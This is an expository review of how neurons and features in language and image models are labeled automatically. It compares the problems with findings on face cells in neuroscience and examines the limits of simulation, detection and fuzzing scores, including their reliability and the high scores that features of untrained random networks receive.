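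*NeuronScope* gives each of a neuron's meanings its own label. GPT-4o writes broad descriptions of the texts that most activate the neuron, then splits those descriptions into separate statements. A second model turns the statements into lists of numbers that reflect their meaning, and a clustering program groups similar ones. The method keeps the most central statement from each group and revises it over up to five rounds. In each round, GPT-4o writes eight new versions, and a simulator picks the one that best predicts the neuron's activations. Because the method groups GPT-4o's statements, the number of meanings it finds depends on how GPT-4o happened to describe the neuron.

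The researchers tested the method on four layers in each of three language models, using the 200 most frequently active neurons per layer.

| Model | Meanings per neuron | Score before revision | Score after revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.5 to 5.5 | 0.33 to 0.46 | 0.39 to 0.52 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.2 to 2.5 | 0.45 to 0.60 | 0.55 to 0.66 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2.3 to 2.4 | 0.46 to 0.49 | 0.56 to 0.59 |

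Revision raised the score by 0.05 to 0.10 in every layer. But the labels were already split by meaning before revision, so this comparison shows that revising labels helps, but not that several labels are better than one. The only comparison with an outside method, Choi and colleagues', shows the labels side by side without scores. Some of the improvement may also be luck, since choosing the best of up to 40 versions favours any that happen to suit the test texts. Neurons that are active unusually often may also not be typical of the rest.

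The number of meanings found for a neuron is a doubtful measure of its polysemanticity. For one Llama neuron, the older method gave a single label about American cities such as Corvallis and Rolla, often mentioned with a university. *NeuronScope* gave three: the token "Rolla", towns linked to notable institutions, and any town in the world. These are the same idea at three levels of generality. Meanings can also be lost before the final labels. The first descriptions of another neuron included words such as "Calculate" and "Compute", but its six final labels are all about programming code, with several overlapping, and none mentions calculation.

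The method is weak at identifying combinations of conditions. It instructs GPT-4o to split each description into "multiple independent semantic activation conditions", and no later step checks whether two conditions have to occur together. If the first description of the AND unit mentioned years and fruit separately, the method could describe it as an OR unit with two labels. GPT-4o may still keep a combination in one sentence, as it did for a neuron that is active on the symbol "#" when it marks a comment in Python code. To establish that the neuron requires both conditions, the method would also have to test "#" outside Python comments, and Python comments without the "#" token.

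## How does the choice of test inputs shape a label?

Researchers can discover only the responses that their test inputs produce. In 2005 the neuroscientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field argued that this had distorted the standard account of V1. Most experiments had used spots, bars and gratings, which look little like natural scenes. Electrodes had also mostly picked up large, very active neurons.

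Testing neurons on a wider set of images often gives surprising results. Wang and Ponce (2026) point out in *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* that even V1 neurons often respond more to some photographs than to others, for reasons that aren't obvious to a viewer. A single neuron in the visual cortex might respond strongly to a centipede, a truck and a bridge.

### Face cells and objects that look like faces

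Neuroscientists call a neuron a face cell if it responds more to faces than to the other objects in an experiment. Many of these cells are in the inferotemporal cortex, which specialises in recognising objects. Whether "face" is a good label for them depends on which other objects the researchers tried.

Sharma, Vinken and colleagues (2024), in *Face cells encode object parts more than facial configuration of illusory faces*, showed eight monkeys 100 pictures of objects in which people see a face that isn't there, and 100 pictures of the same kinds of object without the illusion. Face cells tended to respond more strongly to the pictures with illusory faces. Across 208 recording sites in the central part of the region, the preference for real faces and the preference for illusory ones correlated at 0.70.

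These cells seem to respond mostly to parts of objects, such as round or dark spots, that are common in faces and in things that resemble them. Three further tests counted against the label "things that look like faces". First, people rated how easily they could see a face in each picture, and their ratings explained at most about 2 percent of the variation in the face cells' responses. Next, the researchers cut the pictures into quarters and shuffled them. Among people who said they never mentally reassembled the pictures, the difference in ratings between illusory faces and ordinary objects fell to 15 percent of its original size, while the cells' preference fell only to 37 percent in the central part of the region and 57 percent in the front part. Finally, the quarters containing the illusory "eyes", shown on their own, produced at least 75 percent of the original preference in the cells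 but only 16 percent of the original difference in people's ratings.

Sharma and colleagues also fitted a model of each site's responses using only pictures without real or illusory faces. The sites' predicted preferences for illusory faces correlated with their actual preferences at 0.71 or higher. Vinken and colleagues reported in 2023 that the same approach predicts a preference for real faces. A researcher could therefore have predicted that these cells would respond to faces without ever testing them with one.

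Showing objects one at a time can also hide what a cell responds to. Face cells usually seem to ignore bodies, but *The neurons that mistook a hat for a face* reports recordings from two monkeys viewing complex natural scenes. Their face cells responded to the part of a scene where a body implied there should be a face, even if something else was there.

Pictures of objects don't reveal everything about face cells, though. Shi, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*, recorded face cells while monkeys looked at 1,525 faces and 1,392 other objects. They used an image network to describe each picture with 60 numbers, f₁ to f₆₀, and looked for the weights that best predicted each cell's firing rate:

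rate = c₁f₁ + c₂f₂ + … + c₆₀f₆₀

They calculated the weights twice for each cell, once from its responses to faces and once from its responses to objects. If the cell treated all pictures alike, the two sets of weights should agree. In the 151 cells they analysed, the two sets were not clearly correlated, and the weights from one kind of picture explained none of the variation in responses to the other. The object weights did consistently favour pictures with face-like properties, which fits the results of Sharma and colleagues. So a cell's responses to objects can show that it prefers faces, but not which faces it prefers.

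The timing of the responses helps explain the mismatch. From 50 to 100 milliseconds after a face appeared, the cells used roughly the same weights as for objects, but the weights then changed within about 20 milliseconds. The main preferences reversed in 62 percent of the cells, and cells became sensitive to details such as the distance between the eyes and the shape of the chin. Given enough cells, a program could identify individual faces better from the later responses. "Face" therefore describes the early response reasonably well but the later response poorly. Grace Lindsay, a neuroscientist at New York University, argues in The Transmitter's *Switching neural code may solve ongoing face recognition debate* that researchers should abandon strict definitions of tuning, in which a cell has a fixed response to certain stimuli.

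This difficulty doesn't fully carry over to artificial units. As a check, Shi, Bi and colleagues applied the same analysis to units in the image network and found that the units' face and object weights agreed. Each unit computes one activation per image from fixed weights, so it has no later response that could differ from the first.

### Searching for a cell's favourite image

Researchers can reduce their dependence on a fixed set of pictures by letting a cell's responses determine what they show next. *XDream* (Xiao and Kreiman, 2020) describes a method of this kind, which Carlos Ponce and colleagues had used on monkeys' neurons in 2019. It uses a network, called a generator, that turns a list of numbers into an image. The experimenters show a batch of generated images and record how strongly the cell responds to each. A search program then combines and alters the lists behind the images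 that drew the strongest responses to produce the next batch. Over many rounds, the images evolve towards whatever excites the cell, without anyone having to guess what that is.

Bardon, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Face neurons encode nonsemantic features*, used the method to test whether face cells need a face to respond strongly. They chose cells that responded more than three times as strongly to faces as to other objects, measured from the resting rate. One cell fired 26 spikes per second above its resting rate for human faces, 18 for monkey faces and 64 for the images evolved from its own responses. Overall, the evolved images excited face cells about as much as photographs of faces did.

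The researchers then asked people whether the images contained a face, and how face-like they were on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Images | Answered "yes, a face" | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs of faces | 94% | 4.9 |
| Faces redrawn by the generator | 84% | 3.1 |
| Evolved from face cells | 19% | 1.6 |
| Evolved from cells that preferred other objects | 11% | 1.4 |
| Photographs of other objects | 5% | 1.2 |

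The redrawn faces show that the generator could produce recognisable faces, so its style alone doesn't explain the low ratings. Among natural images, however, the face cells' firing rates correlated with the ratings at 0.44 on average. Testing these cells only with natural images would have given good support for the label "faces".

The evolved images didn't suggest a better label. When people described pictures in one word, 86 percent of answers for photographs of chairs were "chair". For images evolved to excite face cells, the most common answer was "monkey", at 14 percent, and only 4 percent of answers were "face". According to *Visual prototypes in the ventral stream are attuned to complexity*, this type of generator can combine contours, spots, colours and textures in an astronomical number of ways, and the results need not resemble any object. An image can therefore show what excites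 a cell even when no short phrase describes the image. However, the cells belonged to monkeys and the raters were human, so Bardon and colleagues can't rule out that monkeys see faces in these images.

The search also depends on the generator. Wang and Ponce ran two searches at once for each recording site, one with a generator of abstract textures and one with a generator of realistic objects. The table gives the number of searches that significantly raised the firing rate.

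| Region | Textures | Objects |
|---|---|---|
| V1 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| V4, a later visual area | 37 of 38 | 20 of 38 |
| Posterior inferotemporal cortex | 67 of 106 | 65 of 106 |

The researchers would have learned almost nothing about the V1 sites from the object generator alone. In the inferotemporal cortex, the two searches often produced different but equally effective images. At one site, the texture search ended with a brown curved surface and the object search with a bird-like creature on grass.

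A label based on these two images might be "brown surfaces or birds", which would make the site look polysemantic. But the bird's neck contained a similar curved edge. To see whether such shared details were common, Wang and Ponce mapped which parts of the images best predicted the firing rate. Maps from the two searches had a median correlation of 0.13 within the same site and close to zero between different sites. This difference suggests that shared details matter, but the same-site correlation is too weak to rule out separate meanings at some sites.

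The researchers also ran both searches on units in an image network. In every layer they tested, textures produced higher activations than realistic objects, even in the final layer, where each unit is trained to recognise a category of object. The images that activate these final-layer units most are a poor guide to those categories.

### One BERT neuron, three labels

A collection of text can limit what researchers find as much as a set of pictures can. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues showed this with BERT, a Google language model, in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021). They ran 624,712 sentences through the model, taken from questions on the website Quora, two collections of Wikipedia text and a collection of online novels. They recorded the 768 numbers that BERT's final layer produces to represent each sentence and treated each number as a neuron.

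Three collections of text each suggest a clear label for neuron 221, but the three labels are unrelated. The Quora questions that most activated the neuron asked about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and others. The top sentences from one of the Wikipedia collections described events and began with a date, such as "On 15 September 1940". The top sentences from the novels described characters taking out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie.

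All nine sentences quoted in the paper contain a proper name, so the neuron might be responding to names. But names are common in all three kinds of text. To test this, someone would have to check whether sentences with names activate the neuron more than similar sentences without them.

Neuron 221 was not unusual, since Bolukbasi and colleagues found an average of 2.5 different patterns per neuron across the four collections. Six annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences, with two annotators for each set. They did not know whether a set held a neuron's most activating sentences or a random selection. For randomly chosen neurons, both annotators found a pattern in 80 percent of the sets of most activating sentences, compared with only 14 percent of the sets of randomly selected sentences.

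The researchers also tried random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of all 768 neurons. Both annotators found patterns in 82 percent of the sets of sentences that most activated these directions. So a clear theme among a neuron's most activating sentences isn't evidence that the neuron is a meaningful unit, since a random mixture of neurons is just as likely to produce one.

The main explanation is that BERT represents similar sentences with similar activity. The sentences furthest along a direction are therefore likely to be close together and share a subject, whatever the direction means. Each collection of sentences also occupies its own region of the model's activity, so the furthest sentences differ in subject from one collection to another. People's readiness to see patterns may also have contributed, because some of those who judged the sentences found patterns much more often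 than others did.

Pooling the collections may not solve the problem. Suppose a neuron's activation is about 3 for questions about songs and about 5 for descriptions of battles. The ten most activating sentences in the combined text would all be about battles, so they wouldn't show that the neuron also responds to songs. This could happen often, because the ranges of the ten highest activations overlapped in only 38 percent of comparisons between two collections.

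Some relationships between tokens and neuron activation held in all four collections. Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted each collection's sentences into five groups by activation and counted how often 915 common tokens appeared in each group. Within a single collection, a token's frequency rose or fell steadily with a neuron's activation in 23 to 30 percent of cases, compared with 1.7 percent by chance. It did so in all four collections in only 1.9 percent of cases. That is still far more than chance would produce across four collections, so BERT has some directions with a consistent meaning.

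The illusion may be less severe for the neurons that OpenAI labeled. The 768 numbers are a layer's output, whereas OpenAI studied neurons inside the layers, where there is more reason to expect features to line up with single neurons. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that neurons that help to predict one particular token should also behave more consistently. For every such neuron in the study, the most activating texts came from at least two parts of a varied collection called the Pile. But the paper acknowledges that the illusion could still occur if a neuron activated most strongly on only one kind of text.

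The choice of text can determine whether a unit appears to activate at all. Paulo and colleagues ran 10 million tokens of web text through a sparse autoencoder with 131,000 features per layer, trained on the language model Gemma 2 9B. About 15 percent of the features never activated, compared with 1 percent on text closer to what the autoencoder had been trained on.

### Below the highest activations

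Even with varied text, the highest activations may represent only a small part of what a unit does. Suppose a unit is active on 10,000 tokens in a sample. Its activation is about 9 on 100 tokens in song titles and about 3 on 9,900 question words. All the top excerpts will contain song titles, so the label will be "song titles". Yet song titles account for only about 3 percent of the unit's total activation (900 of 30,600), and nearly all the output that later layers receive from it occurs on question words.

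The obvious remedy is to also show the explainer passages that activate the feature less strongly. Paulo and colleagues gave it 40 passages per feature and compared ways of choosing them. The most activating passages often led to short, specific labels that fitted those passages but missed much of the feature's other activity. A random selection of activating passages led to labels that covered more cases but sometimes described the strongest activations less well. When the researchers took equal numbers of passages from ten levels of activation, some labels became too broad to mean much. No method was best in every respect, as one would expect if some features have no single short description.

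People who check labels can make the same mistake as the explainer. Many studies of image networks have asked people whether a label matches a neuron's most activating images. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, object that this measures only recall, the share of activating images that fit the label. If a neuron responds only to dogs, the label "animals" fits all its top images, and the test would not reveal that the neuron doesn't respond to cats or horses.

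Checking a label against every image in a large collection would avoid this but cost about $600 per label. A small random sample is cheaper, but it may contain no dogs. Oikarinen and colleagues instead choose more of the images that are likely to be informative, mainly those that strongly activate the neuron and probably fit the label. They correct for the uneven selection by giving these images less weight, so an image ten times as likely to be chosen as in a random sample counts one tenth as much. This gave similar accuracy with about a thirtieth of the images.

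### Inputs written to test a label

Existing text and images may not include the examples needed to choose between two possible labels. If nearly every hat in a collection is on someone's head, an experimenter can't use the collection to tell whether a unit responds to hats or to people wearing them. To find out, the experimenter has to make a picture of a hat on its own.

Language models can now do this without a person's help. OpenAI had GPT-4 suggest possible counterexamples to its labels. In 2024, Tamar Rott Shaham and colleagues went further with MAIA, which designs its own experiments on image networks. MAIA is an agent, meaning a language model that can use tools and decide what to do next. It can look at the images that most activate a unit, generate new ones and edit existing ones. For example, it could remove the hat from a photograph, see how the activation changes and revise its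 label before running another test. Later agents, including the one that writes 24 test cases by default, do similar work on language models.

These agents test ideas much as neuroscientists do, and they too can miss responses they don't think to test for. An agent that never suspects that a neuron responds to bakeries, for example, is unlikely to write a test sentence about one. The evolving images need no hypothesis, but they may lead to something that nobody can name. The two methods could be combined, with a search finding unexpected inputs and an agent working out what they have in common.

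It isn't yet clear whether the extra experiments lead to better labels. Oikarinen and colleagues used crowd-sourced ratings to compare labels for two image networks, and the best overall came from Linear Explanations, a method that Oikarinen helped to develop and that runs no experiments of its own. It describes a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, such as three parts "dog" and two parts "cat", and it outperformed recent methods based on language models, including MAIA. A weighted sum can describe both weak and strong responses, which may matter more than whether the test images are new.

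### Automatic labels for the brain

Neuroscientists have begun to use automated labeling on their own recordings. They can't play millions of sentences to a person in a brain scanner, so they usually fit a model that predicts a voxel's response to text from a language model's activity on the same text. They can then search any number of phrases for those with the highest predicted responses, and have a language model summarise them. SASC labels voxels this way. At that stage, the label describes the fitted model, which may be wrong about text unlike the stories the person heard.

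In 2024, Richard Antonello, Chandan Singh and colleagues tested such labels by having a language model write new stories to fit them and scanning people's brains as they listened. The stories tended to raise activity in the parts of the brain they were written for. This is a harder test than predicting more of the original recordings, because the researchers chose the new text specifically to test each label. But a voxel contains so many neurons that an accurate label for it doesn't show what any one of them responds to.

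Recordings of single neurons suggest that the difference matters. In *Mapping the neuronal building blocks of human language with language models*, Cai, Kfir and colleagues (2026) recorded neurons across the frontal and temporal cortex while people produced sentences, and used language models to identify what the neurons represented. Some neurons carried information about a word's part of speech or its grammatical relationship to other words. Others tracked the structure of the sentence and the transitions between phrases. The neurons' patterns differed from those in electrical signals pooled over the surrounding tissue.

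The neurons' activity also reflected the sentence in which a word appeared. Using only lists of single words, researchers could have found neurons that respond to verbs, but not those that track a sentence from phrase to phrase.

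## Does a high simulation score show that a label is right?

OpenAI took a simulation score of at least 0.8 to mean that, according to GPT-4, a label accounts for most of a neuron's strongest activity. Other researchers have since used such scores to choose between labels and to compare sets of units. But a label with a high score can still leave out much of what a unit responds to, or include things that don't activate it.

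### What an incomplete label can score

Suppose a unit's activation is 1 for k kinds of input and 0 for everything else. The kinds never overlap, and each makes up a share p of all tokens. The label names only one kind, and the simulator applies it perfectly, predicting 1 for that kind and 0 for everything else.

The average activation is then kp and the average prediction is p. Both are 1 only for the named kind, so the average of their product is also p. That gives everything a correlation needs:

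- covariance = p − kp × p = p(1 − kp)
- variance of the activations = kp(1 − kp)
- variance of the predictions = p(1 − p)

Dividing the covariance by the square root of the two variances multiplied together gives:

score = √[(1 − kp) / (k(1 − p))]

When all the kinds are rare, this is very close to 1/√k, the figure given earlier for a neuron with several meanings. It is 0.71 for two meanings and 0.5 for four, and even 0.5 is more than three times the average for OpenAI's labels.

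If the meanings differ in frequency or strength, the square of the score is roughly the named meaning's share of the unit's total squared activation. When all the activations are equally strong, a label that names a meaning supplying 80 percent of the activity scores √0.8, or about 0.89. Squaring gives extra weight to strong activations, but weak ones can still make up most of the total if they are common. The unit in an earlier example activated at about 9 on 100 tokens in song titles and about 3 on 9,900 question words. On a large sample of ordinary text, "song titles" would score 0.29 and "question words" would score 0.96, so the second label would look almost perfect even though it omits the inputs that activate the unit most.

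Labels can also be too broad. Precision is the share of inputs fitting the label that activate the unit, and recall is the share of activating inputs that fit the label. For a unit that is either on or off, and rarely on, the score is approximately

score ≈ √(precision × recall)

A label that names half of a unit's meanings (precision 1, recall 0.5) gets the same score, 0.71, as a label that covers twice as much as it should (precision 0.5, recall 1). The score alone therefore can't show whether a label is too narrow or too broad.

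A label with no mistakes can also score below 1, because a simulator that predicts exactly when a unit is active may not predict how active it is. If the standard deviation of the unit's nonzero activations is half their average, perfect on-or-off predictions score 1/√1.25, which is also about 0.89.

### Days of the week, but not Thursday

These formulas assume a large sample of ordinary text, whereas OpenAI scored each label on ten excerpts. Huang and colleagues randomly picked 300 of the highest-scoring labels, those with scores of at least 0.8, and checked whether they were also accurate on sentences chosen to expose mistakes.

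They tested each label for two kinds of error. To find inputs that fit the label but don't activate the neuron, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the label and put each into a sentence. To find activating inputs that the label misses, they searched a large collection of text for tokens that activated the neuron, then had GPT-3.5 judge whether those tokens fit the label. They checked the results by hand, found more than 95 percent of the sentences valid, and removed the rest.

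On average, the labels had a precision of 0.64 and a recall of 0.50. In other words, about a third of the inputs that should have activated a neuron didn't, and half of the inputs that did activate it didn't fit its label. The F1 score, which combines the two measures, was 0.56:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The neuron labeled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another. A neuron labeled as responding to four-digit years was active on 1959 but not on 2003. Another, labeled "color-related words", was active on "violet" and "pink" but not on "magenta".

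Very faint responses explain little of the shortfall. Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero, which could have lowered the recall, but F1 rose only to 0.60 when they fitted a separate threshold for each neuron.

The labels still did much better than random pairings. When Huang and colleagues paired labels with randomly chosen neurons and kept the threshold at zero, F1 was 0.00.

Among the 300 labels, F1 had a correlation of −0.1 with the original simulation score, so a label at 0.95 was no more likely to pass the new test than one at 0.82. This may not hold across the whole range of simulation scores, because all 300 labels came from the top 0.6 percent. Within such a narrow band, the correlation can be close to zero even if labels scoring 0.8 are generally far better than labels scoring 0.1.

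### The years 2000 and 2001

Huang and colleagues give a simple example of how a faulty label can get a perfect score. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000", but its label is "years 2000 and 2001". Half of the label is wrong, so its precision is 0.5 if the test includes both years equally often.

In OpenAI's test, the five top excerpts all contain "2000", and the label correctly predicts activity there. The mistake lowers the score only if "2001" also appears somewhere in the ten excerpts. If a share n of all excerpts contain "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random excerpts does is:

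1 − (1 − n)⁵ ≈ 5n

If one excerpt in 1,000 contains "2001", the chance that "2001" appears alongside "2000" in one of the top excerpts is about 0.5 percent, so the label will usually get a perfect score. On a large sample of ordinary text in which the two years were equally common, the label would score 0.71.

### Which measures notice a bad label?

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) tests whether 18 ways of scoring labels have this kind of weakness. Its example uses six pictures (two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo) and a neuron that is active only on pets. The last column is the number of pictures that both fit the label and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do at least one.

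| Label | Recall | Precision | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Recall gives "pet" and "animal" the same score, and precision gives "pet", "dog" and "cat" the same score. Only the overlap gives the right label a higher score than all the others.

The researchers turned this into two general tests. They started with a good label for each neuron, recorded as a list of inputs that fit it. In one test, they randomly deleted about half of those inputs to imitate a label that is too narrow. In the other, they added random inputs until the list was about twice as long, to imitate a label that is too broad. To count as usable, a measure had to give a lower score after each change for more than 90 percent of neurons.

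Correlation passed when calculated on a random sample of inputs, as did four other measures, including F1 and the overlap in the table. Deleting inputs lowered the correlation for 99.4 percent of neurons, and adding wrong ones lowered it for 99.9 percent. But when half of the sample came from the highest activations, as in OpenAI's procedure, adding wrong inputs lowered the score for only 60 percent of neurons. So the problem is mostly the choice of test inputs, not the use of correlation.

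Balanced accuracy, the usual summary for detection and fuzzing, also failed with labels that were too broad. Suppose a feature is active in one passage in 1,000, and a label covers those passages plus an equal number of others. If a detection test uses 20 random inactive passages, there is a 98 percent chance that none of them fits the label, in which case the broad label gets the same score as the right one. Tests that rely only on newly written text miss labels that are too narrow, because text written to fit a label can't show what the label leaves out.

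The choice of measure also affects whether researchers can pick out the right label from a list. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng took units with known meanings, such as those in the final layer of an image network, and scored each unit with both correct and incorrect labels. Correlation reached 0.88 on random inputs and 0.66 on OpenAI's mixture, on a scale where 1 means that every correct pairing outscored every incorrect one.

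Passing these tests is only a minimum requirement for a measure, because the score also depends on someone applying the label correctly. In their study of crowd-sourced ratings, Oikarinen and colleagues found that raters misjudged whether a picture fitted a label about 13 percent of the time. If a concept appears in 1 percent of pictures, a single rater with that error rate will wrongly accept about 15 pictures for every one accepted correctly. Even if a unit is active for exactly the pictures that show the concept, the correlation between its activity and the rater's answers will be only about 0.21. Language models that apply labels make mistakes too, so a low score doesn't prove that a label is wrong.

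### A rule that never reads the label

Chen found that some methods that ignore the label still score well, which suggests that a simulation score is not a reliable measure of a label's quality. One such method uses the order of the excerpts in OpenAI's published data, which list each neuron's five most activating excerpts before the five random ones. It predicts 1 for every token in the first five excerpts and 0 for every token in the others. Across 400 GPT-2 XL neurons, this rule scored 0.227 on average, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's predictions, and it beat GPT-4 on 287 of the neurons.

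GPT-4 didn't see the excerpts in this order, so it couldn't have used the rule, and Chen thought of the rule only after looking at the data. But a simulator can raise its score both by identifying which excerpts are more active overall and by identifying which tokens are active within an excerpt. Chen's rule does only the first, and crudely. A method that knew each excerpt's true average activation, but nothing about individual tokens, would score 0.288. An average of 0.160 therefore doesn't show that the simulator can tell which tokens activate a neuron. The shortcut is a less likely explanation for scores of 0.8, which are far above what it achieves on average.

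Chen found stronger clues in the fuzzing tests on Neuronpedia. For a set of 500 features of GPT-2 small, most passages were 17 tokens long, and 91 percent of the activating ones had their highest activation on the middle token. The marks therefore nearly always included the middle token in activating passages and rarely did in the others. Answering yes whenever the middle token was marked gave a balanced accuracy of 0.979, and just counting the marks gave 0.969. The language models that read the labels had 0.838. Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen rebuilt them from the website's code.

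To remove the position clue, Chen cut 64-token passages from ordinary web text so that the strongest activation could fall anywhere in the passage. Each feature had five passages that activated it and five random ones. The commercial model Jev averaged 0.331 over 49 features with the right labels and 0.013 with labels from the wrong features. Always predicting the middle token scored 0.003. Most of Jev's score, 0.285, came from differences between tokens within a passage. The open 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.194 with the right labels and 0.019 with the wrong ones. These labels clearly contain information about what activates the features.

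Chen also asked whether the position clue had changed which features scored highest. Jev's scores were higher on Neuronpedia's passages than on the new ones (0.478 compared with 0.331), but the two sets ranked the features similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.73. The ranking from Neuronpedia's passages correlated less with the ranking from the middle-token rule, at 0.51. So Chen did not show that the clue reorders features, but could have missed a modest reordering with only one simulator and 49 features from a single autoencoder.

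### Scoring the same feature twice

A good measurement is reliable, meaning that repeating it gives much the same result, and valid, meaning that it measures what it is supposed to measure. A scoring method that counted the letters in a label would be perfectly reliable but not valid. A method whose results change at random can't be a valid guide to individual units, even if its average over many units is informative.

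van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, studied only reliability. They used about 250 features from each of two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. For each feature they collected up to 100 of its most activating passages, drew ten at random, had a language model write a label from them and scored it. They did this five times per feature.

They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC):

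ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

The variance within features comes from scoring the same feature more than once. If the variance is 0.01 between features and 0.03 between repeats, the ICC is 0.01/0.04, or 0.25. A value of 1 means repeats agree perfectly, and a value of 0 means one score for a feature doesn't help predict the next. Estimates can fall slightly below 0. Researchers conventionally regard values under 0.5 as poor.

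The table gives the ICC for simulation scores when van der Ben and colleagues changed one thing at a time.

| What changed | Pythia-160M | Apertus-8B |
|---|---|---|
| The random draw of passages | −0.02 | −0.05 |
| The collection of text | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| The model that wrote the label | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| The wording of the label | 0.86 | 0.93 |

Scores for the same feature barely agreed from one draw to the next, and the ten best features in different draws overlapped about as much as chance would predict. But when the researchers kept the test passages fixed and only paraphrased the labels, the scores were stable, although using the same model to write and score the paraphrases may have made them more stable. So the simulator seems to respond more to a label's meaning than to its exact wording. Labels written from different draws also remained similar in meaning, which suggests that changing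 the passages caused more of the instability than changing the labels.

Detection was more reliable than simulation across draws, but its reliability was still poor, with an ICC of 0.18 for Pythia and 0.07 for Apertus. Fuzzing reached 0.35 and 0.16, but it was the only one of these tests that was also unreliable when only the wording changed. Averaging several draws can help. For an ICC of 0.18, a standard formula gives a five-draw average a reliability of about 0.52. Averaging doesn't help to rank features when the ICC is zero or below.

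These results may make simulation look worse than it is. Van der Ben and colleagues say their simulation test predicts the activation on each token, but in their published prompt they ask for one number per passage. With only a few passages per feature, a correlation based on one number per passage can vary a lot by chance. Chen used a simulator that predicted the activation on every token, and kept each feature's label fixed. When Chen split the passages in half, both halves ranked the features very similarly, with an estimated consistency of about 0.9.

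Choosing between labels for the same feature was harder. Most of Chen's features had two labels, and the higher-scoring one differed between the two halves 25 to 31 percent of the time, compared with about half the time if the choice were random. Some labeling systems pick the highest-scoring of many candidates, so their choices may partly reflect luck.

This unreliability comes from the choice of passages and from the language models that write and apply the labels, unlike the variation in a brain cell's firing. People who label units could still reduce it by scoring each unit on several samples of text, much as neuroscientists average over repeated presentations of a stimulus.

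Unreliable scores also make methods hard to compare. For simulation on Pythia, the random draw of test passages accounted for 59 percent of the variation in scores, and the type of sparse autoencoder for less than 7 percent. A difference between two published averages could therefore come from the passages drawn, although averages over many features were more stable than scores for single features.

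### Labels for a network that has learned nothing

A reliable score and an accurate label still don't show that a unit reflects anything the network learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this by labeling features of Pythia language models with random weights. The models had between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. Some had their original weights from before training, and the researchers randomised the weights of others after training. They trained sparse autoencoders on these models and on the trained ones, then had a language model write and score labels for 100 features from each autoencoder.

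In many cases, features of the random models scored about as well on fuzzing and detection as features of the trained models. The gap was wider in the smallest models, and an earlier study by Bricken and colleagues found that scores distinguished trained from random one-layer networks. Heap and colleagues also tested a trained model in which they replaced the numbers representing each token with fresh random noise every time the token appeared. Labels for that model scored close to chance, so the tests can detect a complete lack of structure.

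The random models still contain structure because they represent each token consistently. The word "papers" enters the network as the same list of numbers each time, and random layers transform that list without destroying it. A feature can then respond to "papers" even though the network has learned nothing about paper. In one untrained model, such a feature was active on the word in passages about abrasives, essays and vehicle documents. Its label correctly identified the word, but added that "papers" usually refers to written documents, which doesn't fit the passages about abrasives.

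Scoring tests can therefore work properly and still give high scores in random networks. "The word papers" would be a correct label for that feature, but the score isn't evidence that the feature plays a part in some learned skill. As with the random directions that Bolukbasi and colleagues tried in BERT, some of the structure people describe comes from the text or from how the network represents it, regardless of what the particular unit does.

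Heap and colleagues did find a difference that didn't show in the average scores. They measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. In the trained models, the spread increased in later layers, as one would expect if later features respond to more abstract things. In the random models, most features stayed tied to one or a few tokens, and features with a wider spread tended to have lower-scoring labels. Only the trained models had features that responded to many different tokens and still had high-scoring labels. So Heap and colleagues don't claim that autoencoders learn nothing useful from trained models.

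*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a related test, in which the language model is trained but part of the autoencoder stays random. When the researchers used five features at a time to predict properties of a text, partly random autoencoders did only 3 to 8 percent worse than fully trained ones. So good results on a standard test are again weak evidence that a method has found the network's own features.

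### What to report with a score

On its own, a simulation score shows how well one particular model, given the label, predicted a unit's activations on one particular set of texts. If the score drops to nearly zero when the unit gets another unit's label, the content of the label must be responsible for the predictions. Many automatic labels pass this test, so they do describe something about their units. Further controls are needed to show that a label is accurate and complete:

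| Control | Problem it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Labels from other units | The simulator makes similar predictions whatever the label |
| The best rule that ignores the label | The way researchers built the test gives away answers |
| A large random sample of text | The label is too broad, or omits common weak responses |
| Rare inputs that fit the label | The unit ignores part of what the label covers |
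| Activating inputs at every strength | The label omits some of the unit's meanings |
| Several draws of passages | The score depends on which passages the researchers happened to use |
| The same method on a random network | Features score well without any learning |

Some of these controls take little computation. Chen's rules need no language model, and testing labels from other units only doubles the number of simulations. For comparisons between studies, van der Ben and colleagues recommend reporting the text collection, how the passages were chosen, the number of draws, the model that wrote the labels and at least one measure of stability.

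In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) point out that a score depends on both the quality of the label and how easy the unit is to understand. They adapt existing tests to measure ease of understanding without a label. These tests help show whether a unit has a consistent pattern, but someone still has to describe that pattern in words.

How much checking a label needs depends on its use. A researcher who searches a model's labels for units related to medicine can inspect the results and discard the mistakes, so a label that names only one of a unit's two meanings is still useful. But if no label mentions medicine, the researcher can't conclude that the model has no such unit, because a label may have left that meaning out.

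## Does a label say what a unit does for the rest of the network?

Even a label that predicted a unit's activation perfectly would not show whether later layers use that activation. Huang and colleagues describe this as the difference between information a network encodes and information it uses.

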